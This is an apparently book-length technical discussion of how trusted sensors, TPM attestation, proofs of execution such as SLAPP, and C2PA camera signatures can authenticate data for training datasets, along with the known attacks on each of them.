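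A quote describes software, so a designer still has to connect it to a sensor reading. Microsoft researchers Stefan Saroiu and Alec Wolman proposed two ways to do this for phones in *I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message* (2010). Their patent application, *Trusted Sensors* (2011), gives the details.

One design needs no hardware beyond a TPM in the phone. A hypervisor, a program that runs several operating systems side by side, divides the phone into virtual machines. The user's apps run in guest machines that have no direct access to the trusted sensors. When an app requests a location, a separate machine that the user can't open reads the GPS receiver and the clock, has the TPM sign both values, and passes the result to the app. Malware in a guest machine can discard the signed reading but can't alter it without invalidating the signature. The protection fails if someone breaks into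 the hypervisor or the machine that reads the sensors.

The other design puts TPM-like circuitry inside each sensor. The GPS receiver signs its own reading before any of the phone's software handles it, so a compromised operating system can't alter the reading without invalidating the signature. This design would also remove the unprotected connection between the image sensor and the chip that held the key in Haider and Rinner's camera. Every sensor would need a processor that can compute signatures, and a faster one costs more and uses more power.

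These sensors probably wouldn't have secure clocks, so Saroiu and Wolman use a counter in the phone's TPM to establish when someone took a photograph. The phone takes a signed GPS reading that includes the time, takes the photograph, and then takes another GPS reading. Each sensor increments the counter and signs the new value along with its data. If the counter values are in order and the two GPS times are less than a minute apart, the phone took the photograph within that minute. The server also has to know which sensors belong to which phone. It learns this at registration, when the TPM and every sensor sign the same nonce. A phone that is already compromised when it registers could register false sensors.

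Even a reading signed inside the sensor can mislead a recipient who doesn't know the sensor's settings. Liu and colleagues point out that some GPS receivers have a simulation mode, in which they report places they have never been. They solve this by signing the settings together with the reading. They built a trusted GPS for laptops using a hypervisor, and another for phones and tablets using TrustZone, a protected area of ARM processors that the ordinary operating system can't reach.

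Trusted sensors also can't verify what a person types in. Saroiu and Wolman give the example of an app that maps the spread of flu. A trusted GPS receiver can authenticate the user's location, but the user could still lie about being ill. A training set built from these reports could then pair an authentic location with a false label.

### The Trusted Sensing Peripheral

In *Towards Trustworthy Participatory Sensing* (2009), Dua, Bulusu and colleagues described a working device they had built when no phone on the market had a TPM. They wanted to collect traffic data from ordinary drivers, and a transport researcher had asked them why a driver who likes an uncongested route wouldn't tamper with the data to keep others off it. Their Trusted Sensing Peripheral is a separate circuit board that the driver carries along with a phone. It has a temperature sensor, a GPS receiver, a small microcontroller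 with 8 kilobytes of memory, an Atmel TPM and a Bluetooth module. The phone forwards the board's readings to a server called the portal.

The TPM signs a SHA-1 hash of each batch of readings with a 2,048-bit RSA key. The board then sends the readings with a sequence number, the 20-byte hash and the 256-byte signature, so a two-byte temperature is sent with 276 bytes of hash and signature. The portal uses the certificate for the board's attestation key to check that the phone changed nothing, and uses the sequence numbers to detect replayed readings.

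Dua, Bulusu and colleagues refined the design and measured it more thoroughly in *Combating Software and Sybil Attacks to Data Integrity in Crowd-Sourced Embedded Systems* (2014). The portal now sends the board a task that specifies which sensors to read and how often. The board repeats the task in its first signed response, so the portal can check whether the phone altered the task on the way.

Each attestation, a signature over a batch of readings, takes 1.72 seconds. Sending it takes another 0.3 seconds, so the board can report at most about once every two seconds. That is fast enough for temperature or traffic readings but far too slow for signing individual video frames. Signing with the TPM uses about half as much energy as signing in software on the microcontroller, but the board still uses about three times as much energy as it would with no security. The hardware cost about $300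 in 2010, including about $6 for the TPM at bulk prices. The researchers expected mass production to bring the total below $50.

They also projected a battery life of over 80 days at one signed sample every 30 seconds. Their published measurements support this only if the board's three 2,500 mAh batteries are wired in parallel, which combines their capacities. The board draws 50 mA while signing, 42 mA while sending and 0.08 mA while idle, which averages about 3.4 mA over a 30-second cycle. At that rate, the batteries would last about 93 days in parallel but about 31 days in series, which is the usual way to get enough voltage from 1.5-volt cells. A month is still practical for a device that people carry and recharge.

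### Software that cannot change after loading

Like other attestations of start-up software, a quote won't show that an intruder has since taken over the running program, because nothing extends the registers when that happens. This is a serious gap for a sensor that runs for weeks between restarts.

Dua and colleagues considered several existing remedies, including Flicker and Terra. Flicker suspends the whole operating system while a small piece of protected code runs. The special processor instruction and TPM operation it needs took 0.9 seconds on a desktop computer, and the researchers expected a phone to freeze for longer. Terra uses a TPM to check an application as it loads and then isolates it in a virtual machine, but malicious device drivers can still attack the application while it runs.

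Instead, they tried to build a board whose software nobody can change. Its microcontroller stores instructions and data in separate memories and can't execute anything from the data memory, so an intruder who sneaks in code disguised as data has no direct way to run it. The 2009 board accepted new firmware through a cable, but the 2014 design permanently disables every usual method of reprogramming. The only remaining connection is Bluetooth, and the board checks the size and format of each incoming packet before processing it.

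The researchers argue that because the firmware is fixed, the TPM needs to attest only to its version number. This is weaker evidence than a hash of the firmware, because altered firmware could report the same number. The number is informative only if the box really is closed. Dua and colleagues acknowledge that in 2008 other researchers permanently injected code into a device with this kind of separated memory. They argue that their precautions would stop that attack, but they report no attempt to break into the box. Their evaluation covers speed, energy and the detection of phones that report false data. Closing the box also prevents them from repairing any bug they discover after the board has left the workshop.

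### One chip for each identity

In a Sybil attack, one person poses as many. A dishonest driver could run hundreds of imitation phones on a powerful computer and have them all report the same traffic jam. The project's grant report, on the database Grantome, describes students who created a virtual traffic jam by submitting such false reports.

Comparing contributors with one another doesn't help much here. A portal that rejects unusual readings will accept the false jam if the imitation phones outnumber the real ones, and if a system scores contributors by reputation, the imitations can raise each other's scores. Dua and colleagues also rejected software-only checks such as SWATT, in which a server has a device hash its memory in an unpredictable order and times the response. A device with altered software has to look up the original contents of the altered parts, which slows it down. But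 an attacker who imitates the device on faster hardware can do the extra work and still respond on time.

The TPM makes each identity depend on a physical chip. A computer that imitates the board can reproduce its firmware and readings but has no certified attestation key to sign them with. At $300 a board, a thousand fake drivers would cost $300,000. At the hoped-for $50, they would cost $50,000, which might be worth paying for a valuable enough target. Each certificate is tied to a chip rather than a person, so someone could also put ten genuine boards in one car and appear to be ten drivers in the same traffic jam.

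### Catching a phone that falsifies averages

Forwarding every signed reading wastes energy and bandwidth, so a phone may average ten readings and send only the result. The TPM never signed that average, and the phone could have made it up. Dua and colleagues designed a protocol that lets the portal catch such a phone by spot checks:

1. The phone sends an average and keeps the signed readings from which it calculated it.
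2. The portal decides at random whether to check that average. If so, it asks for the readings.
3. The portal verifies the TPM's signatures, recalculates the average and compares the two.
4. If they differ, the portal can reject everything the phone sends from then on.

The phone has to commit to an average before it learns whether the portal will check it. If the portal does check, the phone can't invent readings to match that average, because it can't forge the TPM's signatures.

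Suppose the phone falsifies each average with probability p and the portal checks each one with probability q, independently. Any given average then exposes the phone with probability pq. Let E be the expected number of averages that the portal receives up to and including the one that exposes the phone. The portal always receives at least one. With probability 1 − pq, that one exposes nothing and the wait begins again, so

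E = 1 + (1 − pq)E

which gives E = 1/(pq). If the phone always lies (p = 1) and the portal checks a fifth of the averages (q = 0.2), E is 5. Dua and colleagues write the same quantity as an infinite sum and describe it as the number of averages the portal accepts before detection. Strictly, it includes the one that gives the phone away, so in this example the portal accepts four false averages and catches the fifth.

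A fraction p of the averages are false, so the expected number of false averages is p × 1/(pq) = 1/q. The portal checks a fraction q of all the averages, so the expected number of checks is q × 1/(pq) = 1/p.

| False averages (p) | Checked averages (q) | Averages until caught | False ones among them | Checks made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 50% | 20% | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 10% | 20% | 50 | 5 | 10 |
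| 10% | 10% | 100 | 10 | 10 |

These formulas explain two of the experimental results. Dua and colleagues found that checking 20% of the averages detected the false reporting within about six false averages, however often the phone reported them. They also found that the number of checks needed depended almost entirely on how often the phone reported false averages. This surprised them, but it follows from the formula for the number of checks, 1/p, which doesn't include q.

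The figure of six is typical, but a run can be longer. The probability that a phone sends six false averages in a row undetected is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. To have a 99% chance of detecting a phone that sends false averages, the portal has to allow for 21 of them at this checking rate. A phone that sends only one false average, at the moment when it matters, has an 80% chance of going undetected.

The Sybil defence makes the penalty more effective, because a banned phone needs another board before it can rejoin under a new identity. A traffic service may already have acted on the phone's earlier false averages, but a developer who has recorded which board each average came from can go further than the protocol and delete all of that board's averages before training. This removes any honest averages too, because the phone keeps signed readings only for the latest average, so the portal can't check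 the earlier ones.

### Attacks on the chip itself

All of this depends on the TPM keeping its private keys secret. Dua and colleagues assume that the chip is "tamper-proof as claimed". To support this, they cite an attack on an obsolete TPM, which took specialised skills, about six months and around $200,000 of equipment. Liu and colleagues, however, note that the TPM specification doesn't require manufacturers to make the chip tamper-proof.

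Later attacks often took much less time and equipment. In 2017, researchers discovered that Infineon's TPMs had generated RSA keys with a hidden pattern that let an attacker calculate some private keys from the public keys, without touching the chip. In 2019, another team announced TPM-FAIL, an attack that recovered elliptic-curve signing keys from an Intel TPM and an STMicroelectronics chip by measuring how long the signatures took. The vendors issued firmware updates, and owners of affected Infineon chips also had to replace their keys. Neither attack would have worked directly on the peripheral, which had an Atmel chip and used RSA, but they show that extracting a key from a TPM doesn't always take a laboratory and half a year.

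*faulTPM* (2023) describes an attack on AMD's firmware TPM, which runs inside the computer's main processor instead of on a separate chip. The attackers, at the Technical University of Berlin, disturbed the processor's supply voltage at a critical moment, which defeated its secure boot and gave them full access to the TPM's secrets. According to SoS-VO's *AMD TPM Exploit*, a news item from an online community for security research, the attack took about $200 of parts and several hours with the machine. AMD stresses in *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection* that the attacker needs physical access. That requirement is a real obstacle to attacking a company laptop, but someone who contributes sensor data already has the device at home.

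Two flaws that became public in August 2026 affect the Sybil defence more directly. They were in the reference code that the Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium that writes the TPM specification, publishes for manufacturers to build on. Both flaws could let an attacker obtain a certificate for an attestation key that isn't in a TPM.

Before certifying an attestation key, an authority normally encrypts a secret so that only the TPM's endorsement key can decrypt it. The TPM releases the secret only if the attestation key is in the same chip, so returning the secret shows that the chip holds both keys. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) describes a flaw in how the TPM code managed memory. The code used the same slots for keys and unfinished hash calculations, and a slot could keep a key's name after the key was gone. An attacker could use the leftover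 name to make the TPM attest to a key stored elsewhere.

Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026) describes the other flaw, which let an attacker work out the authority's secret by sending the TPM many specially constructed messages and timing its attempts to decrypt them.

An attacker with a falsely certified key can keep it in ordinary memory and sign any reading with it. By repeating the process with one genuine TPM, the attacker could obtain credentials for many fake sensors, unless the authority limits how many keys it certifies for each chip. According to CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026), both attacks require privileged access to the TPM's commands. This requirement protects an organisation from its ordinary users, but people who contribute data from their own computers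 usually have such access.

The peripheral's older TPM 1.2 chip did not use this code, but someone rebuilding the sensor today would probably choose a TPM 2.0. AMD and Intel confirmed that their products were affected. On 12 August, CERT still listed the status of 31 of the 37 vendors as unknown, including Infineon, Nuvoton and STMicroelectronics, which all make TPMs.

Manufacturers can fix both flaws with firmware updates, but these can take a long time to reach every device. Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT10-11 Guidance* (2026) therefore recommends defences for the server as well. The server can counter the memory flaw by comparing two name fields in the TPM's statement, which are identical only if the key is outside the chip. It can counter the timing flaw by no longer accepting RSA endorsement keys or by setting a deadline. The timing attack requires about one decryption for each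 of the padded secret's 2,048 bits. If the fastest affected TPM takes a tenth of a second per decryption, a deadline of 100 seconds allows about 1,000 decryptions, fewer than half the number the attacker needs.

Switching to elliptic-curve keys avoids that timing flaw, but those keys have had other flaws. *CVE-2026-6923* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reports that an attacker next to a TPM can extract a type of elliptic-curve key used to set up encryption. The notice rates the severity as low.

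The board's owner may be able to falsify readings without extracting a key. Someone who opens the case could cut the connection between the microcontroller and the TPM and send the TPM invented temperatures, much as they could with the wire inside Haider and Rinner's camera. If the TPM required a password, the attacker would also have to obtain it, perhaps by eavesdropping on the connection before cutting it. Even if the TPM is tamper-proof, preventing this attack requires making the rest of the board tamper-resistant or putting the key inside the sensor, as in Saroiu and Wolman's second design. The owner could also alter what the board senses without tampering with the board, for example by driving slowly. Dua and colleagues exclude this kind of manipulation from their threat model.

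### Algorithms that have aged

TPM 1.2 supports only RSA for public-key cryptography and only SHA-1 for hashing, and SHA-1 is now obsolete. SHA-1's designers intended that finding a collision, two messages with the same hash, would take about 2⁸⁰ attempts. Osborn and Challener report that an attack in 2005 reduced this to 2⁶⁹, and that estimates had fallen to about 2⁶¹·⁵ by 2013. Researchers produced an actual collision in 2017.

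This doesn't let a dishonest phone replace a signed temperature with another one. The phone would need to find a second message with the same hash as the one the TPM has already signed, which is much harder than finding any two messages with the same hash. A collision helps an attacker who can choose both messages in advance and get the TPM to sign one of them, but the phone doesn't choose the readings. The danger is greater for software measurements. A dishonest firmware developer could prepare a harmless version and a malicious version with the same hash, get the harmless one approved, and install the other.

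TPM 1.2 had no simple way to replace SHA-1. Osborn and Challener explain that the stronger SHA-256 produces hashes 12 bytes longer, which would have made the chip's key records too big for RSA to encrypt in one step. TPM 2.0 therefore restructured the records and lets manufacturers choose from an extensible list of algorithms.

The peripheral's RSA signatures are still hard to forge with ordinary computers, but a large quantum computer could forge them, as it could the camera's BLS signatures. Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026) announced a version of TPM 2.0 with quantum-resistant attestation and endorsement keys. An update can't add these keys to the peripheral, because its TPM doesn't support them and its designers permanently locked the firmware. Anyone who wanted to keep collecting data this way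 would have to replace every board.

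## A smart meter that proves how its data was collected and processed

Dua and colleagues' portal could catch a phone that falsified averages because it could request the original readings. An electricity company may not be able to do this, since detailed meter readings can reveal a household's habits. The company may instead let each meter process its own readings and send only the result. Malware on the meter can then send a false result, and the company has no readings to check it against.

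Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy*, designed SLAPP for this problem. With each result, a meter using SLAPP sends a cryptographic proof that approved software took the readings, stored them and did the calculation. They built a prototype meter around a small microcontroller, then moved it to a larger one in an extended version of the paper, *SLAPP* (2025).

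### Learning from readings the company never sees

In federated learning, the company's server sends the current model to every meter. Each meter trains the model further on its own readings and returns the new weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The server then combines them:

new W = W + η · Σᵢ (Oᵢ − W) / m

Here W is the current weights, Oᵢ is the weights returned by meter i, m is the number of meters and η sets the step size. If η is 1, the result is the average of the returned weights.

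Malware can change a meter's stored readings before training, or skip the training and make up the weights. Averaging gives little protection against made-up weights. Suppose 100 meters take part and an attacker wants to shift the shared weights W by Δ. One compromised meter can return W + 100Δ, which adds Δ to the average. Statistical defences look for such outliers, but many assume the attacker controls only a limited number of devices. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes point out that companies often install the same type of device everywhere, so a single software flaw can give an attacker control of many of them at once.

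Local differential privacy is a way to collect statistics instead of training a model. Each meter adds random noise to its reading before sending it, so the company learns little about any one household but can still estimate how common each reading is. The prototype uses Basic RAPPOR, in which a report is a row of bits, one for each possible reading. The first time a reading occurs, the meter randomises the bits and saves the result to reuse whenever that reading recurs, because the company could average out fresh noise over repeated reports. It then randomises the saved bits again for each report.

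The server corrects for the noise when it estimates what share of meters had a given reading:

estimated share = (c/n − q − f(p − q)/2) / ((1 − f)(p − q))

Out of n reports, c have a 1 for that reading. The first step replaces a bit with a coin toss with probability f. The second step sends a 1 with probability p if the remembered bit is 1, and with probability q if it is 0. The division in the estimate scales up the weak signal that remains after the noise, and also scales up forgeries. With f = 0.5, p = 0.75 and q = 0.5, a compromised meter that always sends a 1 adds as much to the estimate as 3.5 honest meters with that reading, and it can do this for every possible reading in the same report.

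### From signed results to proofs of execution

Signing the result doesn't solve this problem, because malware can submit a false result for signing. Attestation, such as a TPM provides, adds evidence about the software in the meter's memory. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) explains why this evidence is still insufficient. The approved software may be in memory without ever having run, or it may have stopped halfway. Malware could also replace it during the calculation and restore it before the check. Attestation also doesn't show that the software produced the number the meter sends.

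They proposed a proof of execution, which ties a result to one complete run of a particular function:

1. The server sends the device a request that names the function and contains a fresh challenge.
2. A protected component on the device, the root of trust, starts the function.
3. The function runs from its first instruction to its last without interruption and produces an output.
4. The root of trust signs the function's code, the challenge and the output together, or computes a message authentication code over them.
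5. The server checks the result against its own copy of the code.

The design, later named APEX, adds a small circuit to a very simple microcontroller. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) describes how the circuit controls a single bit, EXEC, that no software can change. The bit is 1 only if the function ran properly and nothing has altered its code or output since. The data memory must also not have been changed during the run by other software or by direct memory access (DMA), which lets peripherals write to memory without going through the processor. The device then includes the bit in its attestation. The circuit increases the number of registers by about 2% and lookup tables by about 12%, whereas the cheapest TPM costs about ten times as much as the microcontroller.

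De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues argue that such proofs make it possible to build sensors that "cannot lie", even if malware controls all the other software. But their scheme covers only functions that take no outside input and use nothing from earlier runs. A meter in a federated-learning system needs both the current weights from the server and a dataset built up over days. The server must never see this dataset, so the meter can't send it there after each run and get it back, authenticated, before the next, as it could with public data. The meter itself has to protect the dataset between runs.

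### Two worlds on one chip

SLAPP does this with TrustZone-M, a version of ARM's TrustZone for microcontrollers. TrustZone-M divides the chip into a Secure World and a Non-Secure World. Hardware assigns memory and many peripherals to one world or the other, and software in the Non-Secure World can't read or change anything in the Secure World. That software can call the Secure World's functions only at fixed entry points, so malware can't jump into the middle of a function and skip its checks.

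The Secure World contains SLAPP's root of trust and keys. The software that reads the energy module and trains the model stays in the Non-Secure World, where malware may also be running. If all of this software ran in the Secure World instead, a flaw in any of it could expose the keys, and the company would have to replace protected code whenever it wanted a new calculation. In the 2025 prototype, that design needed 71.3 KB of protected program memory for federated learning, while SLAPP needed 17.4 KB.

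A single run works as follows:

1. The server signs a request containing the name of a function F, its inputs I and a counter c.
2. Ordinary software on the meter passes the request to the Secure World, which checks the signature and makes sure that the counter is higher than the last one it accepted.
3. The Secure World switches off interrupts, the signals that make a processor leave one task for another. It then computes h, a hash of the request and all the software in the Non-Secure World.
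4. F starts in the Non-Secure World and passes the stored dataset to a Secure World function, CheckState. This hashes the dataset and compares the result with the hash saved after the last approved run.
5. F does its work, such as adding a reading. It then calls another function, SetState, which saves the hash of the new dataset only if the earlier check succeeded.
6. F returns its output O. If the dataset failed the check, the Secure World produces no proof. Otherwise, it signs H(h ‖ O) and switches interrupts back on.
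7. The server recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the approved software and verifies the signature.

The server also has to inspect F's code, because the Secure World can't detect a function that uses the dataset but never calls CheckState.

For federated learning, the server first requests a run that empties the dataset, then one run for each reading, and finally a run for the training. The first proof shows that the dataset started empty, and each later proof shows that approved software made the only change since the previous proof. When training starts, the server therefore has proof that every entry came from an approved reading, although it has never seen any of the readings. Malware can still read or destroy the dataset, which is in ordinary memory, but altering it would make the next check fail.

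### What the proofs cost

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes implemented SLAPP with three kinds of cryptography. One version uses a symmetric message authentication code, another uses the common elliptic-curve signature ECDSA, and the third uses Sphincs+, a signature designed to resist quantum computers.

| | 2024 prototype | 2025 prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Processor speed | 32 MHz | 110 MHz |
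| RAM | 16 KB | 256 KB |
| Program memory to hash | 32 KB | 256 KB |
| One proof, symmetric key | under 0.5 s | 0.67 s |
| One proof, ECDSA | about 2.5 s | about 1 s |
| One proof, Sphincs+ | about 100 s | about 20 s |

The symmetric version became slower on the faster chip because it had eight times as much program memory to hash.

Both papers report that SLAPP takes about 1% longer to run than a meter that does the same cryptography but runs F inside the Secure World. This figure therefore measures the time added by running F outside, and doesn't include the time needed for the proof. When the 2025 meter adds one reading to its dataset, the whole operation takes 682 milliseconds. The function itself takes 8 of those, and preparing the proof takes nearly all the rest. This delay hardly matters for a meter that takes one reading an hour, but it would be too long for a sensor that needs many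 proofs per second.

In the smart-meter case study, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes connected the 32 MHz board to a PZEM-004T, an inexpensive energy-measuring module. Collecting one noisy reading for the private statistics took 2.30 seconds. For federated learning, the meter trained a small neural network to recognise unusual patterns of energy use. Adding a reading took 1.98 seconds, and locally training a network with eight hidden units for 100 passes over the data took 21.84 seconds.

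The 2025 meter instead trained a network to forecast electricity demand an hour ahead. The network had one layer of eight neurons, and training it on 120 hourly readings, or five days' worth, took 3.76 seconds. That is much faster than before, but the meter made only five passes over the data. The server checked and combined the results from 500 meters in less than a second.

The case studies use the symmetric version, in which the meter and the server share a key. An outside developer who bought the results would need proofs from the ECDSA or Sphincs+ version.

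### Letting other tasks interrupt

Switching off interrupts keeps malware from taking over the processor during a run, but it also stops every other task. The 2024 meter would have been unresponsive throughout its 21.84 seconds of training. Signing with Sphincs+ would probably extend this to more than a minute, because the Secure World doesn't switch interrupts back on until it has signed the result.

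*Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) presents PEARTS, a system that removes this restriction from ordinary proofs of execution. Another task can interrupt the function at any time. The Secure World first locks the function's memory and peripherals, then records when the interruption starts and ends. If the other task tries to use a locked resource, the Secure World logs the attempt and allows it, because blocking it might stop something urgent. The server receives the log with the proof and rejects the result if the log shows interference or if the function was paused for too long.

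With one task running, PEARTS slowed eight test programs by 10.6% to 19.8%. With eight competing tasks, the worst slowdown was 26.8%. PEARTS extends ordinary proof of execution, so a meter with a private dataset would also need something like SLAPP's CheckState and SetState.

PEARTS also takes control of the DMA hardware away from ordinary software and logs any transfer that would interfere with the approved function. SLAPP's published steps switch off interrupts but, unlike APEX, do not check for DMA. Malware might therefore set up a transfer in advance that overwrites a reading while the function is using it, unless the Secure World already controls the DMA hardware.

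### What the 100% claim covers

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes write that SLAPP distinguishes poisoned data from authentic data with "100% true positive and true negative rates". Taken at face value, this would mean that it catches all poisoned data and never rejects authentic data. They base the claim on their security argument rather than on measurements from a large sample of attacks. The argument is that nobody can produce a valid proof without running the approved software on the authentic dataset.

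They also simulated six attacks, four on the private statistics and two on federated learning. The attacks changed the software, the stored data or the final result. SLAPP detected all of them, as one would expect, since each change alters something the proof covers. The tests are useful evidence that the prototype follows the design, but they don't test the design's assumptions.

The meter's proof is reliable only if the approved function has no exploitable bugs. An attacker who finds one may be able to make the processor execute approved instructions in the wrong order, which changes the result but not the hash of the software. According to *Tiny-CFA* (2020), APEX by default does not protect against such attacks. *Tiny-CFA* adds a record of the path execution took through the code, which the server can also check. SLAPP has no such record and relies on the company to find bugs before installation.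 Any bug the company misses will be present in every meter with the same software.

The claim about good data also depends on how "good" is defined. A meter that loses power halfway through a run can't produce a proof, and a meter with newer software than the server's copy produces a proof that doesn't match. The server has to reject both results, even though nobody attacked either meter.

Malware can also withhold data, for example by ignoring the server's requests every evening. The server would detect that proofs were missing, but not why. Malware could instead hold a 6 p.m. request and run it at 3 a.m. The counter only keeps the requests in order, so the server needs to set a deadline for each reply.

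### The cable to the energy module

Even with perfect software, SLAPP protects a reading only once the microcontroller receives it. In the prototype, a PZEM-004T module measures the electricity and sends its readings to a driver in the board's Non-Secure World. The proof covers the driver's code, so malware can't alter the driver undetected. But neither version of the paper describes any authentication between the module and the board. As with the wire inside Haider and Rinner's camera, someone could therefore connect a device that reports half the real consumption, and the proof would still be valid.

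Malware might do something similar without touching the wires. The driver is in the Non-Secure World, so other software there may be able to send the module commands between runs. If the module accepts commands that change its settings or reset its counter, the approved software could later read a misleading value. Joia Neto and colleagues want proofs to protect the settings of a chip's peripherals for the same reason, but settings stored in an external module would need separate protection.

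Both versions of SLAPP exclude physical attacks, including fault injection, the type of attack that extracted secrets from AMD's firmware TPM. The 2025 version also explicitly excludes manipulation of what the device measures. These exclusions are serious for a smart meter because the householder always has access to it and may have a financial reason to tamper with it. A module with its own signing key would protect the cable, but the householder could still route some of the current around the module.

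Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes suggest combining SLAPP with a more robust way of averaging the meters' weights, to limit the influence of the few meters that somebody has physically manipulated. This makes sense because physical tampering usually requires a visit to each meter, while malware can spread to thousands. But it may not help when the manipulation looks ordinary. Suppose a household is already bypassing its meter when the company starts training the model that detects unusual energy use. The meter's readings are low but steady, and every proof is valid, so the model may learn to treat the theft as normal. The company can't check the readings for suspicious patterns, because they never leave the meter.

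## Cameras that sign photographs: the Nikon Z6III and the Google Pixel 10

An electricity company chooses its meters and keeps a copy of their software, but someone collecting photographs for a dataset can usually do neither, because the pictures come from many makes of camera owned by strangers. Since the early 2000s, some manufacturers have sold cameras that authenticate each picture, mainly for courts, insurers and news agencies. Newer cameras and phones do this with a public standard called C2PA, so a developer can use the same software to check pictures from different manufacturers' devices.

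### The keys inside Canon and Nikon cameras

Canon introduced its first verification kit in 2002. Supported cameras added a block of data to each picture, which anyone with the kit could use to check whether someone had altered the picture. The 2007 version of the kit cost about $700. In November 2010, the Russian security company ElcomSoft announced in *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* that it had extracted the secret keys from Canon cameras and used them to authenticate doctored pictures. According to Computerworld, one of these showed an astronaut planting the Soviet flag on the moon.

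In *Forging Canon Original Decision Data*, Sklyarov (2011) explained how the system worked. He found unexplained 20-byte fields in files from his own EOS 30D. Twenty bytes is too short for a public-key signature but matches the length of a SHA-1 hash, so he suspected that the camera was computing message authentication codes, which its firmware confirmed. Every 30D used the same 256-bit key, except that each camera replaced the last 32 bits with its own body number, which anyone could read in the picture file. Someone who extracted the key from one 30D could therefore forge pictures from any of them.

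In Canon's later models, every camera had its own key. But the verification kit used whichever key the picture file specified, and the body number was a separate input, so according to Sklyarov, a forger who knew one camera's key could forge the data for any camera.

Nikon used digital signatures instead, so its verification software needed only a public key. But the private key was still in the camera, and ElcomSoft extracted it. *Nikon Image Authentication System* (Katalov, 2011) lists nine affected models and treats signatures from all of them as worthless. ElcomSoft reported the problems to both manufacturers and received no meaningful reply.

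Schneier (2011) recalled in *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked* that he had co-authored a paper fifteen years earlier on using a hash chain to limit the damage from a stolen key. In a hash chain, each new record includes a hash of the previous one. If someone else has kept a copy of a recent record, a thief can't insert a forged picture earlier in the chain without being noticed.

Sklyarov thought that Canon could not fix the cameras it had already sold. For future models, he recommended keeping the key in a processor that never reveals it and preventing the camera from running anyone else's code. Without the second measure, an intruder's code could make the processor sign a forgery without extracting the key.

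### How a Content Credential works

C2PA is short for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that wrote the standard. It calls the signed record attached to a file a Content Credential or, in technical documents, a manifest. Version 2.3 of the standard, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), describes how a camera or program creates one:

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as the camera model, the location or the edits someone has made.
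2. It hashes the picture file, leaving out the space reserved for the manifest, and stores the hash as another assertion.
3. It writes a claim, which lists the assertions along with a hash of each one.
4. It signs the claim with its private key and attaches its certificate.
5. It places the finished manifest in the reserved space.

The signature covers only the claim, but this protects everything else too. If someone changes a pixel, the picture no longer matches the stored hash. If they replace the stored hash, the assertion that contains it no longer matches the claim. If they change the claim, the signature check fails.

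A validator, the software that checks the manifest, also has to decide whether to accept the certificate. A certificate authority signs the camera's certificate, another authority may sign that authority's certificate, and so on up to a root authority. The signer includes all the certificates below the root, and the validator looks for the root on its own list. C2PA publishes such a list, and users can add other authorities. C2PA calls a manifest "valid" if the signature and certificate pass certain checks, and "trusted" if the certificate also leads to an authority on the list. Anyone can create their own certificate, so a valid manifest that isn't trusted is weak evidence of who signed it. Even "trusted" describes only the signer's certificate. Under the design principles in C2PA's *Content Credentials*, validation doesn't determine whether the picture's history is good or bad.

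Certificates expire, but people may want to check a photograph decades later. The signer can obtain a time stamp, a signed statement from a time-stamping authority that the signature existed at a particular time. If the certificate was valid then, the validator can accept the signature even after the certificate expires.

An authority can also revoke a certificate early, for example because someone has stolen the key. A validator can check for this online. The standard recommends that the signer also check just before signing and attach the authority's reply, which helps people who check the picture offline. But that reply doesn't show whether the authority revoked the certificate later.

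If someone edits the picture in a program that supports C2PA, the program adds a new manifest that refers to the old one. The validator can check the edited picture against the hash in the new manifest, but it can't check the old hash, because the original pixels are no longer in the file. If the new manifest lists a crop as the only edit, a developer who doesn't have the original has to trust that the editing program recorded the edits correctly.

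### Signing a picture the camera did not take

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware 2.00 for the Z6III, making it the first Nikon camera to support the company's new C2PA service. Photographers applied for a certificate through Nikon's website and loaded it onto the camera. Nikon (2025) wrote that this would let them prove that a photo "was taken with a Nikon camera". Because the company expected that some camera functions might cause problems, it restricted shooting while signing was on and did not add credentials to pictures edited in the camera. But the camera still signed multiple exposures, which combine several pictures into one.

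Adam Horshack, a photographer with two Z6IIIs, found the flaw within about a week. He had loaded a certificate onto only one of them. In Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025), he describes the following steps:

1. With the camera that had no certificate, he photographed a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack".
2. He moved the memory card to the camera that could sign.
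3. He switched on multiple exposure and selected the photograph on the card as the first of two exposures.
4. He set the blending mode to "Lighten" and took the second exposure with the lens cap on.

In this mode, the camera compares the two exposures at each point and keeps the brighter value:

result = max(first exposure, second exposure)

The second exposure was black, so the result was the first exposure unchanged. The camera signed it, and the picture passed verification in an online tool run by the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes the standard.

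The forgery was already in the picture when the camera computed the hash. The camera hashed the finished picture correctly and signed it with a genuine key, and the certificate led to a real authority. Horshack did not extract a key or, as he pointed out himself, break any cryptography. Sklyarov's second recommendation was meant to prevent forgeries like this, but Horshack used a feature from the camera's menu and didn't need to run his own code on it.

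The standard has a way to describe such a picture. A program that combines several images can list each one in the manifest as an "ingredient", and a validator can report that an ingredient has no known provenance. If a signed multiple exposure listed its first image this way, anyone who read the whole record would know that part of the picture came from elsewhere. But this works only if the firmware lists every ingredient, and a validator can't tell from the finished picture whether it did.

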